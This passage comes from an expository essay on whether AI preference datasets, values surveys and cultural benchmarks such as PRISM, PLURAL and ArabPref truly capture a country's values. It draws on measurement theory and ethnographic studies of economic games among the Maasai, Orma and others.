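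Toxicity also fell more when the ratings used a finer scale, by 0.242 with the full five-point scale, 0.225 with a three-point version and 0.198 with a choice between agree and disagree. The agree-or-disagree version also dropped neutral ratings, so it used less data as well as a coarser scale.

These experiments measured toxicity but didn't test whether the models represented the people who had disagreed. A model trained on every rating may produce fewer offensive answers and still give everyone the same kind of answer. To test who benefits from a group's choice, Kirk and colleagues ran a simulation with PRISM's American sample. They repeatedly drew 100 people, selected the chatbot those people rated highest on average, and calculated how well it suited other participants. When all 100 were white, their choice seemed to suit the American sample as a whole better than the choice of a representative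 100, but it suited non-white participants less well. Even the most popular chatbot had only a 45 per cent chance of being someone's favourite among the four they saw, so an "American preference" based on it would have misdescribed most of the Americans in the sample.

### Instructions and pay

What annotators are asked to do affects both what they write about and which responses they prefer. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes a response good, but they asked for some conversations about values and some about controversial subjects. This strongly affected the topics, with people asked to discuss a controversy writing more about abortion and gender, and those free to choose writing more about recipes and travel. It also affected which chatbots they preferred. Zephyr-7b did well in controversial conversations but not in open ones, and claude-2 did the opposite. If researchers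 in two countries encouraged different topics, they could find different national preferences even among people with identical tastes.

Ali and colleagues defined each quality for their participants before the rating. "Helpfulness", for example, meant that a response was clear, complete and relevant. Participants answered a separate question about each quality, and of the responses they rated as emotionally aware, they also rated 20.8 per cent as toxic and 33.5 per cent as stereotyped. The same response could therefore win or lose a comparison depending on whether the instructions asked for empathy or for respect.

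Payment affects who takes part and may affect how they answer. PRISM participants earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. The same sum buys more in Mexico than in Canada, so it may attract different kinds of people in the two countries. Some participants listed Prolific studies among their previous uses of language models, which suggests they were practised at such tasks. Kirk and colleagues admit that people may not have reported their preferences honestly. The highest-rated chatbot continued the conversation, so a participant with six conversations to finish might have rated an offensive model highly because it was more entertaining.

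The checks researchers use to exclude careless workers also shape the sample. Ali and colleagues (2025) required participants to have an approval rating above 95 per cent from earlier Prolific studies, according to the extended version of their paper. People who depend on such ratings for future work have a reason to give answers they think researchers will accept. The researchers also used two attention checks and excluded anyone who finished in under five minutes or gave the same rating on every quality. About a quarter of those recruited were not in the final sample. These checks probably removed many meaningless answers, but if they removed more people from one group than another, they also changed whose views the data contain.

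Neither study varied the pay, so the size of its effect on the answers is unknown. Researchers could measure it by randomly offering people in one country different rates for the same task, and could test the instructions the same way. If either change shifted the answers by as much as they differ between two countries, researchers could not safely attribute that difference to culture.

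## What surveys and local reviewers can confirm

Developers who claim that a dataset represents a country usually support the claim with a national survey, reviewers from the country, or a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions for the trained model). All three test construct validity, which is how well a measure captures what its makers say it measures.

In *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach divide construct validity into parts that researchers can examine separately. Suppose a developer builds a dataset to measure how much people in the factory worker's home region value supporting their parents. The dataset has content validity if it covers everything people there understand by support. Prompts about money alone would leave out nursing a sick father or asking a mother's advice about marriage. It has convergent validity if its results agree with other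 measures of the same value, such as when annotators who pick dutiful responses also tell an interviewer that children should support their parents. It has predictive validity if the labels predict something observable, such as which annotators send money home the following month.

A dataset can pass one of these checks for the wrong reason. Annotators who want to seem respectable may pick dutiful responses and also give dutiful answers to an interviewer, so the two measures agree because both have the same bias. People may also send payments to follow a norm they resent. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a study of language models as judges, treats construct validity as a matter of degree that depends on context. The same labels might be adequate for choosing a chatbot's tone in a region but not for describing what people there value.

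### Preference pairs made from a survey

Agarwal and colleagues built PLURAL from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They kept 41 of its 59 groups of questions, those about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing. They dropped questions about facts, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal practice, such as how often someone attends religious services. They then drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each sample to the country's population by sex, age and education.

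For each group of questions, language models received a respondent's demographic details and answers, then generated five prompts, each with a pair of responses. These figures multiply to 410,000 pairs, although Agarwal and colleagues report about 500,000. In one example, a worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike at a dangerous factory after two accidents in a month. The preferred response, which fits the respondent's survey answers, advises against it and suggests official channels.

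To test whether the conversion had kept the differences between countries, the researchers trained a classifier to guess which of five countries a respondent came from. It was right 89.4 per cent of the time using the survey answers and 78.0 per cent using the generated pairs, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The researchers also read 50 pairs and judged 98 per cent of them faithful to the answers. Both checks rely on the survey that supplied the data, so although they show that the conversion kept much of the information in the answers, they cannot show that the answers captured anyone's values.

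Agarwal and colleagues tested their trained models against profiles from GLOBE, a study of more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies that scores each society on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and attitudes to hierarchy. GLOBE is separate from the Integrated Values Survey, the source behind the training data. Scoring the models against that survey would have introduced the same circularity, because a model trained on Indian answers could have passed by reproducing them, including any faults. The test still isn't fully independent, because GPT-5 Mini judged the results and was also one of the three models that wrote the training pairs. The researchers also acknowledge that managers are an unusual group.

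They fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, separately for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Each version answered 900 questions about dilemmas, such as whether to give bonuses for merit or to everyone equally, and the judge scored the answers from 1 to 7. The error is the average gap between the model's scores and the country's on the nine dimensions. It fell for all five countries. The smallest drop was 15.7 per cent, for Japan, and the largest was 27.7 per cent, for India, from 1.304 to 0.943.

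The survey answers did help reduce the error. Training on 5,000 pairs written from invented Indian personas cut it by 7.0 per cent, compared with 18.1 per cent for 5,000 pairs from PLURAL. It is less clear that the answers added anything specifically Indian. The real profiles of the five countries differ from one another by 0.494 on average, and the tuned model was still almost twice that far from India's.

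The five tuned models also differ from one another by only 0.089 on average, which limits how much of the improvement can be specific to a country. If a model tuned for another country lies 0.089 from the Indian one, its error against India's profile is at most 0.943 + 0.089 = 1.032. Using that model instead of the untuned one would cut the error by at least 0.272, three-quarters of the cut the Indian model achieved. Most of the gain for India therefore probably comes from something the training sets have in common. One candidate is the instruction, given to the models that wrote the pairs, to take sides and avoid sounding neutral.

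Agarwal and colleagues report this narrowing themselves and attribute it to the training method, because another method kept 30 per cent of the variation between countries, compared with 18 per cent for this one. They also found almost no average change on gender equality. They suggest that matching some countries on this topic would conflict with the safety training that language models already have.

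176 people from India, Brazil and Japan compared responses without knowing which model had written each one. They picked the response "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. The table gives the estimated percentage of choices that favoured the model trained on PLURAL.

| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The untuned model | 72 | 58 | 71 |
| A model trained on Community Alignment | 62 | 52 | not tested |

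The results for India and Japan are clear, but chance could explain both Brazilian figures. The evaluators saw only prompts from the 36 on which the two models' automatic scores differed most, so the percentages don't measure how often people would notice a difference in ordinary use. Of the 143 Indian and Brazilian evaluators, 93 were under 30 and none was over 59.

The question was also about the country rather than the evaluators. Agarwal and colleagues separately asked which response fitted the evaluators' own values, but left those answers out of the analysis because the sample was too small to represent a population. One Japanese evaluator recognised a value without endorsing it, explaining that Japanese society emphasises harmony while they personally cared more about individual expression. An Indian evaluator called a response "quintessentially Indian" because it suggested a WhatsApp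 group for keeping an extended family in touch, which may show familiarity with Indian life more than with Indian values.

### When the same answer means different things

A survey can serve as a standard for other data only if its answers are comparable between countries. This requires measurement invariance, which means that a question measures the same thing in the same way in every group. People who hold a value equally strongly should then give the same answer, on average, wherever they live.

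People can break this condition even when they understand the question. To say whether they "strongly" support their parents, they have to compare themselves with someone, usually the people around them. In *What's Wrong With Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002) described this reference-group effect as a threat to comparisons between cultures.

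Imagine that a researcher could observe how strongly people value supporting their parents, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average is 8 in country A and 5 in country B. A survey in both countries offers answers from 1 to 7. People answer 4 if they think they are like their neighbours, and move up or down one step for each point of difference:

answer = 4 + (own strength − local average)

The average answer is 4 in both countries, so the real difference of three points disappears. A woman whose strength is 7 answers 3 in country A, where the average strength is 8, and 6 in country B, where it is 5. If a typical family from A moves to B and compares itself with its new neighbours, its members answer 4 + (8 − 5) = 7, and the difference reappears.

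Heine and colleagues found that cultural experts agreed East Asians were more collectivist than North Americans, but standard questionnaires didn't show it. The expected difference grew when the researchers changed whom people compared themselves with. People of different cultural backgrounds within one country also differed more than people in different countries did. Some psychologists reply that the questionnaires were right and the experts were repeating a common belief. *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?*, a later study of two international surveys, calls the effect "widely discussed yet under-examined".

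How people tend to describe themselves can also distort comparisons. Replication Index's *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality* (2020) reports that a tendency to rate oneself favourably strongly affected Americans' answers. After a correction for this tendency, Japanese respondents scored higher than Americans on conscientiousness and extraversion.

Asking people to choose between two responses avoids part of this problem, because they don't have to decide what "strongly" means. PRISM's ratings still have the problem, and so does PLURAL, because its pairs start from survey answers. Choices can also mean different things in different countries. Picking a religious condolence may reflect politeness where nearly everyone mentions God to the bereaved, but faith where few people do, so the percentages who pick it in two such countries may not measure the same thing.

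### The dispute over the World Values Survey

Researchers can't observe the strength of a value directly, so they ask several questions about it and check whether the answers are related in the same way in every country. In the simplest version, they assume that

answer = a + b × strength of the value

If b is the same everywhere, a one-point difference in strength changes the answer by the same amount in every country. Comparing national averages also requires a to be the same. In the example above, b is 1 in both countries, but a is −4 in country A and −1 in country B, so the averages are not comparable. The usual test could miss this difference in a if people compare themselves with their neighbours on every question, because all their answers then shift together and the relations between the questions stay the same.

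Even so, widely used scales often fail. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev (2016) describes trying to test an index of self-expression values from the World Values Survey, one of the two surveys behind PLURAL's source. The relations between the questions varied so much from country to country that he could not fit the statistical model. This matters for preference data because Zhang and colleagues took the two main scales for their responses from the same line of research, by Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel.

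Welzel replied in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), which Rudnev published. He objects to making "internal coherence" the main standard of quality. In his view, an index can be valid if it correlates strongly with things outside the survey that it ought to be related to, even when its questions don't correlate with each other in the same way everywhere.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, add a mathematical argument that the test can fail even when everyone understands the question in the same way. Survey scales have ends, so when national averages are far apart, many people in some countries choose the lowest or highest answer. Suppose four people's tolerance of divorce is 3, 5, 7 and 9 on a scale from 1 to 10, and they answer accordingly. In a stricter country, four people are each six points less tolerant, at −3, −1, 1 and 3. The scale has no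 answers below 1, so they answer 1, 1, 1 and 3. Three people with different views now give the same answer, which lowers the estimate of b and makes the test fail.

In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022), Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reject much of this on conceptual and statistical grounds. One disagreement is over whether an index of values is reflective or formative. In a reflective measure, the value causes the answers, as an infection causes both a fever and a cough, so the answers should be related. In a formative measure, the researcher defines the index by adding up its parts, as an index of living standards might add income and schooling, and the parts need not be related. Welzel and colleagues treat values as formative. Meuleman and colleagues reply that Welzel's side has not given enough theoretical reasons for this and has ignored how much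 harder it makes validation. In *Against the Mainstream* (2023), a further response, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert maintain that the test failures are an artefact of differing averages.

The argument about scale ends convincingly shows that a failed test doesn't prove people understood a question differently, but it doesn't prove that they understood it alike. Links with outside facts can't prove that either. An index might predict how democratic countries are even if its questions meant different things to people in each of them. That would be acceptable in a study of democracy, but it would invalidate the value claim, which is about what people mean.

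### Reviewers from the country

Local reviewers can catch errors that a national average would not reveal. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (Liang, Orel and colleagues, 2026) describes their use in ArabPref, a dataset of preferred and discouraged behaviour in the 22 countries of the Arab League, covering 200 topics such as alcohol, business dress and affection in public. The source material, all in English, came from travel blogs, embassies' travel advice and an existing collection called CultureBank. A language model turned it into pairs, and 40 annotators checked the test pairs "to ensure authenticity".

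Liang and colleagues assigned two or three annotators to each country, or at least 44 people if nobody covered more than one. Ninety-five per cent of the annotators lived in their native country, and the rest were native speakers who had spent over 15 years in the region they reviewed. The annotators rejected 15.25 per cent of the English candidates, which is good evidence that the review was more than a formality and that the automatic process makes mistakes local people notice. But they reviewed only the test data. If the same share of the 15,530 English training pairs is faulty, models were trained on about 2,400 pairs that a local reviewer would have rejected.

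The annotators agreed with one another on 90.1 per cent of the preference pairs, but much of this agreement would be expected by chance because they accepted most of the pairs. Two people who each accepted 84.75 per cent of the pairs at random would both accept 71.8 per cent and both reject 2.3 per cent, agreeing on about 74 per cent. On that assumption, the annotators achieved about 62 per cent of the possible agreement beyond chance. They also saw the proposed answer before judging it, and people may accept a plausible statement that they would not have produced themselves.

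The reviewers also agreed about a norm, which they may not support. According to ArabPref, couples should not hold hands in public in Egypt but may do so in Lebanon. An Egyptian reviewer can confirm this and still wish it were otherwise. Travel advice also covers how visitors can avoid giving offence, which is only a small part of what Egyptians expect of one another. Qwen3.6-Plus, a large general model, answered 80.5 per cent of ArabPref's English multiple-choice questions correctly without training on the dataset. Training on it raised a smaller Qwen model's score only from 63.3 to 67.0 per cent. The large model may have learnt from similar travel advice, in which case its score would be high whether or not the advice was accurate.

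Reviewers may also agree because they share a stereotype of their own country. People absorb a picture of their nation from schoolbooks, films and advertisements, and a reviewer with no direct experience of a situation can fall back on it. Replication Index cites a 2005 study by Terracciano and colleagues as evidence that cross-cultural research on personality does not support such stereotypes.

Local judgments can be better than self-reports for some traits. *What do cross-national comparisons of personality traits tell us?* compared several national measures of conscientiousness with behavioural and demographic facts that ought to predict it. The facts correlated strongly with people's perceptions of national character, but not with how people rated themselves. The reference-group effect would explain this, since someone describing a whole nation is less likely to compare it with itself.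 Even so, reviewers' agreement alone doesn't show whether a particular local judgment is accurate.

### Testing for one shared answer

In *Culture as Consensus* (1986), the anthropologists A. Kimball Romney and Susan Weller and the psychologist William Batchelder worked out when agreement counts as evidence of knowledge. Their cultural consensus model estimates how well each informant knows a group's shared answers, which the model treats as correct. The researcher doesn't need to know those answers beforehand.

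Suppose informants in the factory worker's village mark statements as true or false, such as "A married daughter should still send money to her parents." Each informant knows the shared answer with probability D, called competence, and otherwise guesses and is right half the time. Two informants give the same answer whenever both know it, and half the time otherwise:

proportion of matches = D1 × D2 + (1 − D1 × D2)/2

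Rearranging gives

D1 × D2 = 2 × (proportion of matches) − 1

If two informants match on 82 per cent of the statements, the product of their competences is 2(0.82) − 1 = 0.64. Both could have a competence of 0.8, or one could have 1 and the other 0.64, and their answers alone can't show which is true. Adding a third informant makes it possible to calculate each person's competence. If the three pairs match on 86, 77 and 74 per cent of statements, the products are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48, and only competences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 fit all three.

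The researcher can then work out the shared answers, giving more weight to more competent informants. A few informants may be enough. Three with a competence of 0.8 are each right 90 per cent of the time, and their majority is right 97 per cent of the time. This supports CARE's use of a few raters for rules that nearly everyone in a country knows.

The model assumes that one set of shared answers applies to everyone, that informants don't influence one another or share a source of error, and that each person's competence is the same across all questions. To test the first assumption, researchers look for a single underlying factor that explains most of the agreement. By a common rule of thumb, this factor should be at least three times as large as the next one, and nobody should have a negative competence score.

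Suppose older villagers match one another on 90 per cent of the statements and younger villagers do too, but an older and a younger villager match on only 40 per cent. The formula gives 2(0.4) − 1 = −0.2 for such a pair. The village then fails the test, because two probabilities can't multiply to a negative number, so these people can't all be drawing on one set of answers and guessing the rest. Each generation may have its own set, and a dataset with a single "correct" response would have to leave one of them out. Researchers can therefore use the model to detect that a question has no single shared answer, which they would miss if they took a simple majority vote.

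The model cannot rule out a shared stereotype. Reviewers who all learnt the same false picture of their country agree very often, so the model gives them high competence. It also assumes that people who don't know an answer guess evenly between the options. ArabPref's 90.1 per cent agreement gives each reviewer an estimated competence of about 0.9, but two reviewers who knew nothing and accepted every pair would always agree and get an estimate of 1. Researchers could reduce this problem by including statements they know to be false.

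People may correctly agree that a norm exists even if few of them endorse it, so researchers would also need their personal views, which Yao and colleagues collected separately.

### Audits of cultural benchmarks

Developers often test a model trained on preference data by giving it a survey designed for people. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined whether such tests measure anything stable. They used five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

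They then checked whether similarity on a few issues predicts similarity on others. They grouped 65 countries using all six of Hofstede's cultural dimensions and repeated the grouping with fewer. Groups based on only a few dimensions matched the full grouping only slightly better than chance, both in the human data and in the models' answers. A dataset that matches a country's views on religion may therefore not match its views on work or family, which makes content validity more important.

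Khan and colleagues also asked models to answer as people from particular countries. With a standard prompt, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was on average 6.14 times the gap between different countries' answers. An optimised prompt reduced this to 1.94 times, but people in another country were still a better guide than the model. These results concern prompting, so a model trained on good local data might do better.

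Earlier researchers had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, the model picked it for every pair of countries. The forced choice had made indifference look like a preference, which can also happen when an annotator must pick one of two responses. Khan and colleagues conclude that narrow tests can mislead, not that cultural evaluation is impossible.

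Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how much of a model's answer is noise. They gave 12 models ten questions from the Integrated Values Survey, repeating each with different random seeds and with 30 versions of the instructions. For each model and question they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between seeds + variation between wordings) / variation between models

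where each variation is a standard deviation. If the variation is 0.3 between seeds, 0.6 between wordings and 0.8 between models, the ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.13. A ratio above 1 means that noise is larger than the differences a researcher wants to interpret. This happened in 49 of 117 cases, or 42 per cent. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on a map of cultural values, a distance comparable to that between countries.

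The 42 per cent figure is probably too high. Independent sources of noise partly cancel, so statisticians usually square them, add the squares and take the square root. In the example, this gives a ratio of 0.84 instead of 1.13, and the case would pass. Nguyen and Ahmad say they chose the simple sum as an upper bound on noise. But a higher noise estimate makes failure more likely, so the sum is a cautious way to decide whether to trust an answer but can overstate the number of failures.

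Some models refused to answer the most revealing questions. Llama 3.1 8B would not say whether homosexuality or abortion could be justified, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, would not answer a question about national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad excluded these cases because counting a refusal as a perfectly stable answer would have made the models look more reliable. They also stress that their ratio tests reliability, or consistency, rather than validity. A model could give the same answer every time even if that answer had nothing to do with a culture.

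A benchmark can also combine two questions in one score. NormAd-ETI contains 2,615 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries, and a model must judge whether the behaviour in each is acceptable, unacceptable or neither. Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* that "neither" is the right answer when the rule paired with a story is irrelevant to it. In one story, a guest greets and thanks her host, but the rule is about wearing neat clothes. In the hardest version of the test, the model gets the story and the country's name but not the rule, so it can't know that the rule is irrelevant.

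Singh and colleagues asked seven models two separate questions: whether the rule applied and whether the behaviour was acceptable. The table gives the average scores. On these two questions, 0 is the score expected from guessing and 1 is a perfect score.

| What the model saw | Accuracy on the original question | Does the rule apply? | Is the behaviour acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specific rule | 78% | 0.63 | 0.88 |
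| The country and a general value | 61% | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| The country only | 55% | 0.05 | 0.53 |

Given only the country's name, the models scored close to chance on whether a rule applied but still did fairly well on acceptability. The single score doesn't show this difference, so a developer who saw accuracy fall to 55 per cent might conclude that the models contained little information about the countries, when the test had withheld details needed to answer. The benchmark has no human results for comparison, so nobody knows how well local people would do on the same version.

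Asking the two questions separately worked for the two most capable models. The five smaller ones tended to classify a rule as not applicable when the behaviour broke it. Even when given the rule, they did this 38 percentage points more often for unacceptable behaviour than for acceptable behaviour. Human reviewers could confuse the questions too. An annotator who rejects an ArabPref pair may mean that the custom doesn't exist in her country, or that it exists but the pair presents it backwards, and the rejection rate of 15.25 per cent includes both.

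## The case for ethnographic validation

Oh and colleagues wrote that reading their labels as authentic cultural values would require ethnographic validation, but they did not explain why. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, give part of the reason. They think a language model could answer 90 per cent of questions about a culture correctly and still miss much of its depth, and they want developers to evaluate models with ethnographic and other qualitative methods. Applied to preference data, the argument has four premises:

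1. Someone offers the dataset as representing a group's values.
2. What a choice expresses depends on meanings shared by the people who make it.
3. Labels and fixed survey questions do not record those meanings.
4. Fieldwork can recover them.

The conclusion is that anyone who claims a preference dataset represents a culture's values needs fieldwork to support that claim. This is slightly stronger than the premises justify, because they do not rule out an easier method that could recover the same meanings.

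### Whether anyone is making the value claim

The argument for ethnographic validation does not apply to a developer who claims only to please users. If a bank tunes its chatbot on its Mexican customers' choices and complaints fall, the bank needs no further evidence for that claim.

The two claims differ in what would prove the developer wrong. Suppose the customers preferred formal replies, and the bank later learnt that the formal replies happened to put the account balance first. The claim about satisfaction would survive, because the chatbot would still please its users, but a claim that Mexicans value formality would not.

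Developers can slide from the modest claim to the stronger one. Oh and colleagues looked at sample pairs and noticed that the preferences their method emphasised often concerned tone, style or depth of explanation. They took this as a sign that the method "successfully identifies culturally-specific communication preferences". This claim goes beyond prediction, because it would be false if participants had liked those responses for reasons that people everywhere share.

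A product can also depend on the value claim even if its developer never states it. If a chatbot tells the factory worker that daughters in her culture support their parents, it matters to her whether this is true, although the developer promised only a pleasant conversation. The argument therefore applies to any product that tells users what their group believes.

### Winks, cockfights and labels

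The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the standard example of how an act's meaning depends on shared understanding. One boy's eyelid twitches. Another boy contracts his eyelid in the same way to signal to a friend. A third does it to make fun of the second, and a fourth practises the joke alone. A film would show the same movement each time. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* that a thin description reports only the observable movement, while a thick description includes its social meaning, for example that the fourth boy is rehearsing a parody of a wink.

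A boy can signal to a friend by winking only because they both know what a wink is. Among people who had never used the signal, he would just be closing one eye, whatever he intended.

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz made thick description central to ethnography. Schmer-Galunder summarises one of his examples, cockfighting in Bali. An outsider sees men betting on birds fitted with metal spurs, some staking a large part of a year's income on what looks like a losing bet. In Geertz's account, the money matters less than loyalty to allies and saving face, so a researcher who had only a list of the bets would wrongly conclude that the men were bad at gambling.

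A preference label is a thin description. It can record, for example, that an annotator in Brazil chose a religious condolence message, but not whether she did so out of faith or politeness.

Some labels can be understood without thick description. When one response trails off into program code, anyone can see why an annotator preferred the other. Shared meanings matter more when a response concerns duty, respect, faith or family, so a developer could sort the labels and study only the ones on those subjects.

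But the sorting may itself require local knowledge. A developer in California may see advice to repay a gift the same day as sensible budgeting, while people who expect a decent delay may take it as an insult. The premise that meaning depends on shared understanding therefore holds for many labels, and outsiders can't always tell which.

### Open questions as a cheaper substitute

Annotators can make the same choice for different reasons, and people in different countries can understand the same survey question differently. Labels and fixed questions therefore leave out much of what a choice meant. Researchers can also ask open questions. They could collect written explanations and have annotators think aloud while comparing responses, as survey designers ask respondents to do when testing a questionnaire.

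Such methods are much faster than fieldwork. Schmer-Galunder says fieldwork usually takes one to three years and calls it "impractical" as a way of aligning AI. One ethnographer would need seven years to spend a year in each of the seven countries that Oh and colleagues studied.

A few open interviews can recover a meaning that affects people's choices. *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game* (Cronk, 2007) describes interviews with ten men in north-central Kenya about *osotua*. In Maa, the language of the Maasai, the word means "umbilical cord" and also a relationship between people who help each other with gifts. Cronk asked 15 open-ended questions, and the men's answers agreed closely. An osotua partner asks only for what he needs, and the other gives that much if he can, but no more. The gifts need not balance, even over many years, and it is wrong to speak of "paying"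 a partner because osotua is not debt. When the partners die, their children inherit the relationship.

Cronk did the interviews and an experiment based on them within a single month, but he had been doing fieldwork in the area and studying Maa since 1985, so he knew which word to ask about. Someone who arrived with a general list of questions about generosity might never have heard of osotua. The study is therefore a weaker case for the cheaper method than its short length suggests.

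Cronk's experience also shows that fieldwork can overlook things. He writes that earlier ethnographers had paid little attention to osotua, despite its importance to Maasai economic life. He was struck that, after years of asking people about things that mattered more to him than to them, he was finally asking about something they thought very important.

People may also describe in interviews how they ought to behave rather than how they do. One of the ten men said that lying to an osotua partner would end the relationship, but that doing so was unthinkable. To learn whether partners ever exaggerate their needs, a researcher would have to be there when they ask for help.

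Open-ended questions can thus supply much of what labels leave out. Fieldwork has a clearer advantage when researchers don't know what to ask, or when they have reason to doubt that people act the way they say they do.

### Economic games in fifteen societies

Anthropologists have already used fieldwork to interpret choices that people made in experiments designed by outsiders. *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) describes games that 12 experienced field researchers ran in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Like preference labels, the results record simple choices in an unfamiliar task.

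All the researchers ran the ultimatum game, with 564 pairs of players in total. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, usually worth at least a day's wages, with an anonymous partner. If the partner refuses, neither receives anything. A partner who cared only about money would accept any offer. Students in industrialised countries typically offer between 40 and 50 per cent, and they refuse offers of 20 per cent about half the time. In the 15 societies, average offers ranged from 26 to 58 per cent.

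The table shows the results for four of the societies, with the local customs that Henrich and colleagues connect with them.

| People | Average offer | Offers refused | Related custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 | Hunters give up their catch, and other households share it equally |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 | People share meat for fear of gossip and exclusion, and avoid sharing when they can |
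| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | Accepting a large gift creates a debt and lowers the receiver's status |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 | The same as among the Au |

The Hadza refused 9 of the 21 offers that were worth 20 per cent or less of the sum. Henrich and colleagues think the Hadza were punishing people who tried to avoid sharing. The Au and Gnau, however, refused offers of more than half almost as often as they refused smaller ones, and a wish to punish meanness can't explain why they refused such generous offers.

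Henrich and colleagues suggest that these players treated the offers as gifts. In Au and Gnau villages, even an unrequested gift creates a strong obligation. The giver may later demand repayment at a bad time or in an unwelcome form, such as political support, so people often refuse very large gifts. The experimenter recorded refusals in both places, but the Hadza probably refused offers because they were too small, while the Au and Gnau sometimes refused them because they were too large. Preference labels can have the same problem, since two groups may reject a response for opposite reasons.

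This explanation is plausible, but the researchers offered it after seeing the results, and they say only that the custom may be the cause. Ethnographers know so much about a society that they could probably find a custom to match almost any result. If the Au had accepted every offer, a researcher might have said that the Au were used to accepting gifts.

### The harambee game

Evidence from the Orma, a herding people in Kenya, is harder to dismiss as an explanation after the fact. They played a public goods game in groups of four. Each player received half a day's wages and privately decided how much to put into a common fund, which the experimenter doubled and divided equally among the four. If one player contributed 10 shillings, the fund grew to 20 and each player received 5. The contributor lost 5 shillings overall, so a purely selfish player would contribute nothing.

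The Orma immediately recognised the game as similar to *harambee*, a collection that households contribute to when their community decides to build something like a school or a road. They named it "the harambee game". On average they gave 58 per cent of their money, and a quarter of the 24 players gave all of it.

The Orma expect richer households to give more to a real harambee. If the players were applying the same rule, the richer ones should have given more in the game, and they did. Wealth was the only characteristic that predicted contributions once the researchers controlled for age, education, income and whether a player was settled or nomadic. In the ultimatum game, which the Orma did not connect with harambee, wealth did not predict offers.

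This is better evidence than a general resemblance between a game and a custom. The players named the custom themselves, and its rule matches a detailed pattern in the results of one game that was missing from the other. But the sample was small, and the effect of wealth could still be luck. Henrich and colleagues tested for such an effect in 12 sets of results and found it only here. If wealth never mattered and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one of the 12 would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold would be

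1 − 0.95^12 = 0.46

The fit with harambee makes chance a less likely explanation, but researchers would have to find the same result in another group of Orma players to settle the question.

Annotators may also treat a comparison of two chatbot responses as something more familiar. One might approach it like a teacher marking homework and prefer the more complete answer. Another, like a host speaking to foreigners, might prefer the answer that makes her country look good. If people in two countries tended to see the task differently, their labels would differ even if they had the same values. A researcher could discover this by listening to annotators talk about the work, as the experimenters did with the Orma.

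The games also cast doubt on treating a country as one group. In Chile, Mapuche farmers contributed about a third of their money to a public goods game, while their non-Mapuche neighbours contributed 58 per cent. A Chilean average of about 46 per cent would have described neither group. Only 12 people from each group took part, so chance could explain the difference. Across all 15 societies, differences between societies accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in individual ultimatum offers, and the rest was among people within the same society.

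### Naming the situation

If players' choices depend on the situation they think they are in, an experimenter should be able to change those choices by naming a different situation. Cronk tested this with 50 pairs of Maasai men. Both players started with 100 shillings, about a day's wage. The first could give any part of his money to the second. Cronk tripled the gift, and the second player could then return any part of what he had. Half the pairs heard one extra sentence in the instructions: "This is an osotua game."

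Players gave less in the osotua games than in the others, though someone who knew only that osotua involved gifts might have expected them to give more. First players gave an average of 30.8 per cent of their money in the osotua games, compared with 38.0 per cent in the others, and expected over a quarter less in return. Second players returned 25.5 per cent of what they had, compared with 32.5 per cent. This may be because, according to the interviews, osotua partners give only what the other person needs, and nothing in the game suggested that the other player was in need.

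Another result fits this explanation. In the osotua games, second players returned a larger share when the first player had given them less. They may have taken a small gift as a sign that the first player needed his money. In the other games, there was no clear relationship between the amount given and the share returned.

The evidence is fairly good, but not conclusive. When Cronk combined both players' decisions, the difference would have arisen by chance only about 2 per cent of the time on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in one direction. For first players alone, the figure was 11 per cent. The first 25 men to arrive each day played without the extra sentence, and later arrivals played with it. The two groups were similar in age and number of wives, but may have differed in other ways. Five of the men had taken part in the interviews, which could have influenced their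 play, but the effect was stronger when Cronk left them out.

Carolyn Lesorogol found a similar effect among the Samburu, another Maa-speaking people in Kenya (*Bringing Norms In*, 2007). She used the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other must accept the result. In one version, players divided money with no further context. In the other, she presented the decision as sharing meat from a goat, for which the Samburu have well-known rules. Players gave less in the meat version, in line with local custom. A researcher who had run only the standard game might have taken the larger gifts as a measure of how generous the Samburu are in general.

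Her later chapter, *Gifts or Entitlements*, examines how property rights and institutions for punishing norm violators influence behaviour in three games. If such institutions affect what people do, a researcher who attributes every choice to personal values will sometimes mistake the effect of local rules about ownership or punishment for a personal attitude.

The prompts that annotators see can have the same problem. "Should I keep supporting my parents?" and "Should I keep paying my parents?" could describe the same monthly transfer. In a place where people distinguish help from debt as sharply as the Maasai do, annotators might prefer different answers to the two questions. A developer who saw only one version could mistake the effect of its wording for the annotators' settled view about families.

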